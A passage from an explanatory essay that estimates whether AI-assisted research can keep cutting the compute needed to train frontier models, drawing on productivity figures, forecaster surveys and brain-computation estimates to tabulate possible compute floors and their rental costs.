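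### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, also asked whether the present feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × (research effort gained per capability point) × (capability points gained per unit of efficiency) > 1.

Capability is measured on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and both growth terms are in natural logarithms. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to keep the pace from falling. Those 4.5 points must therefore be enough to double research effort, which is about 15% per point.

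To estimate the actual gain per point, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the start of that period did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. The researchers conclude that feedback is not yet self-sustaining, although it appears to be getting stronger.

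The conclusion is less certain than the two percentages make it look, because the threshold depends on r. If efficiency improves 10× a year instead of 3×, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would exceed it. The break-even point is roughly 7× a year. But Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold productivity gain very likely an overestimate. If staff are only twice as productive, the gain is about 4% per point, and efficiency would have to improve about 50× a year for the loop to sustain itself. I think the loop probably falls short of that today, mainly because the productivity figure comes from staff judging themselves, and people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them.

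In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters have been more doubtful. In an August 2025 survey that the paper cites, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave 8%. Those forecasts predate most of the productivity figures above.

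The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. If AI systems were good at improving only the work that uses half of a training run's compute, then even cutting that half to nothing would leave the run needing half as much compute as before, and further progress would depend on the other half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as in tuning code for speed, and less with new network designs. That fits the kinds of improvements agents have found so far. Speed tuning can also bring only limited gains, because code can't run faster than the chip's peak speed.

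To measure how strong the loop is, they would like companies to publish how fast their efficiency is improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They note that almost no data on agent spending is public, although companies presumably have it in their accounts.

### Where the fall might stop

The requirement cannot fall forever. Eth and Davidson expect that there is a physical limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do, and that r must fall to zero as methods approach it. They see no good reason for that limit to be only slightly beyond the first AI that can do AI research, since training such an AI will most likely take far more computation than a person's brain uses while growing up.

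Estimates of how much computation the brain does are very rough. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match what a brain does, and most of the methods he compared gave between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's learning up to age 30 takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, with a range of 10²² to 10²⁶. Ajeya Cotra used the same calculation that year as one of her reference points for forecasting advanced AI.

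The largest training runs have long since passed the middle estimate, which is about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The Grok 4 run used about 500 times the estimate. No person knows as much as Grok 4, but people learn some things that current models struggle with, and they do so from far less material. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words by the age of 30. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much.

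The difference in computation is far smaller than the difference in data. On the middle estimate, the brain uses about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for every word it takes in, while V4 Pro's pretraining used about 3 × 10¹¹ per token, one ten-thousandth as much. The comparison is crude, since a person also sees, touches and moves, but it suggests that a model that learned as much from each word as a person does would not necessarily need less compute to train, because it might do more computation on each word. Such a model would be most useful in fields where good training text is scarce.

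Steven Byrnes expects a much larger fall. In his essays *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that language models are not the kind of AI that will eventually surpass people, and that a learning method closer to the brain's could do so with very little training compute. On this view, the requirement could fall in one step when somebody finds the method, and the yearly rates measured on language models wouldn't help predict when. The brain shows that some such method exists, but not that people or AI systems will find it soon, or that it would run well on chips, which are organized very differently from brains.

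There are also reasons to think that the floor for a useful general model is higher than the brain comparison implies.

A model that serves everyone needs far more knowledge than one person has, and it can't store facts about law, chemistry or Portuguese that weren't in its training data. Training once on a trillion different tokens, with 10 billion active weights, takes 6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula, and a larger model or a second pass takes more. The distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 lost far more in science than in mathematics, which also suggests that the need for broad knowledge limits how far the requirement can fall. A model that looks facts up instead of storing them would avoid some of this compute, but it would still need enough training to interpret what it finds.

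A newborn also starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. The human genome is far too small to specify the strength of every connection in the brain, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. But the genome may still encode a very good learning method, which evolution found through an enormous amount of trial and error. In AI, the equivalent of that trial and error is research compute, which the figure for a final training run leaves out.

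Finally, if the advantage of the best known methods grows with the size of the run, a developer trying to reach a capability with 10²² FLOP would gain less from them than at 10²⁵ FLOP. The requirement would then fall more slowly the further it had already fallen, unless researchers found methods designed for small runs.

The range for the brain gives three possible floors on the compute needed to train a capability that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The table assumes, as before, H100s running for 100 days at $2.50 an hour.

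| Floor (FLOP) | Total fall from 5 × 10²⁶ | Years to reach it at 10× a year | H100s for 100 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 5× | 0.7 | 29,000 | $170 million |
| 10²⁴ | 500× | 2.7 | 290 | $1.7 million |
| 10²² | 50,000× | 4.7 | 3 | $17,000 |

If retraining could never take less than 10²⁶ operations, it would remain limited to large companies and governments, and accelerated research could halve the requirement only a little more than twice. A floor that high seems unlikely for the abilities of today's models, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp can write working software and took one twenty-sixth as much compute to train. It is more plausible for abilities that no model has yet.

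If the floor were 10²⁴ FLOP, thousands of companies and universities could afford the run. Chips that would take 100 days for a run of Grok 4's size could do 10²⁴ FLOP in under five hours, if the steps of training could be completed that quickly. That would remove most of the obstacle that retraining poses, and a leading company's AI researchers could test a complete new model several times a day.

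With a floor of 10²², a person with three chips could do the training run, and the loop could keep going for much longer before r had to fall. If the first doubling took one month, the 15 or 16 doublings needed to reach that floor would take less than four months at r = 2 and more than 20 years at r = 0.7. The $17,000 would cover only the final run, and only for someone who already knew the method.
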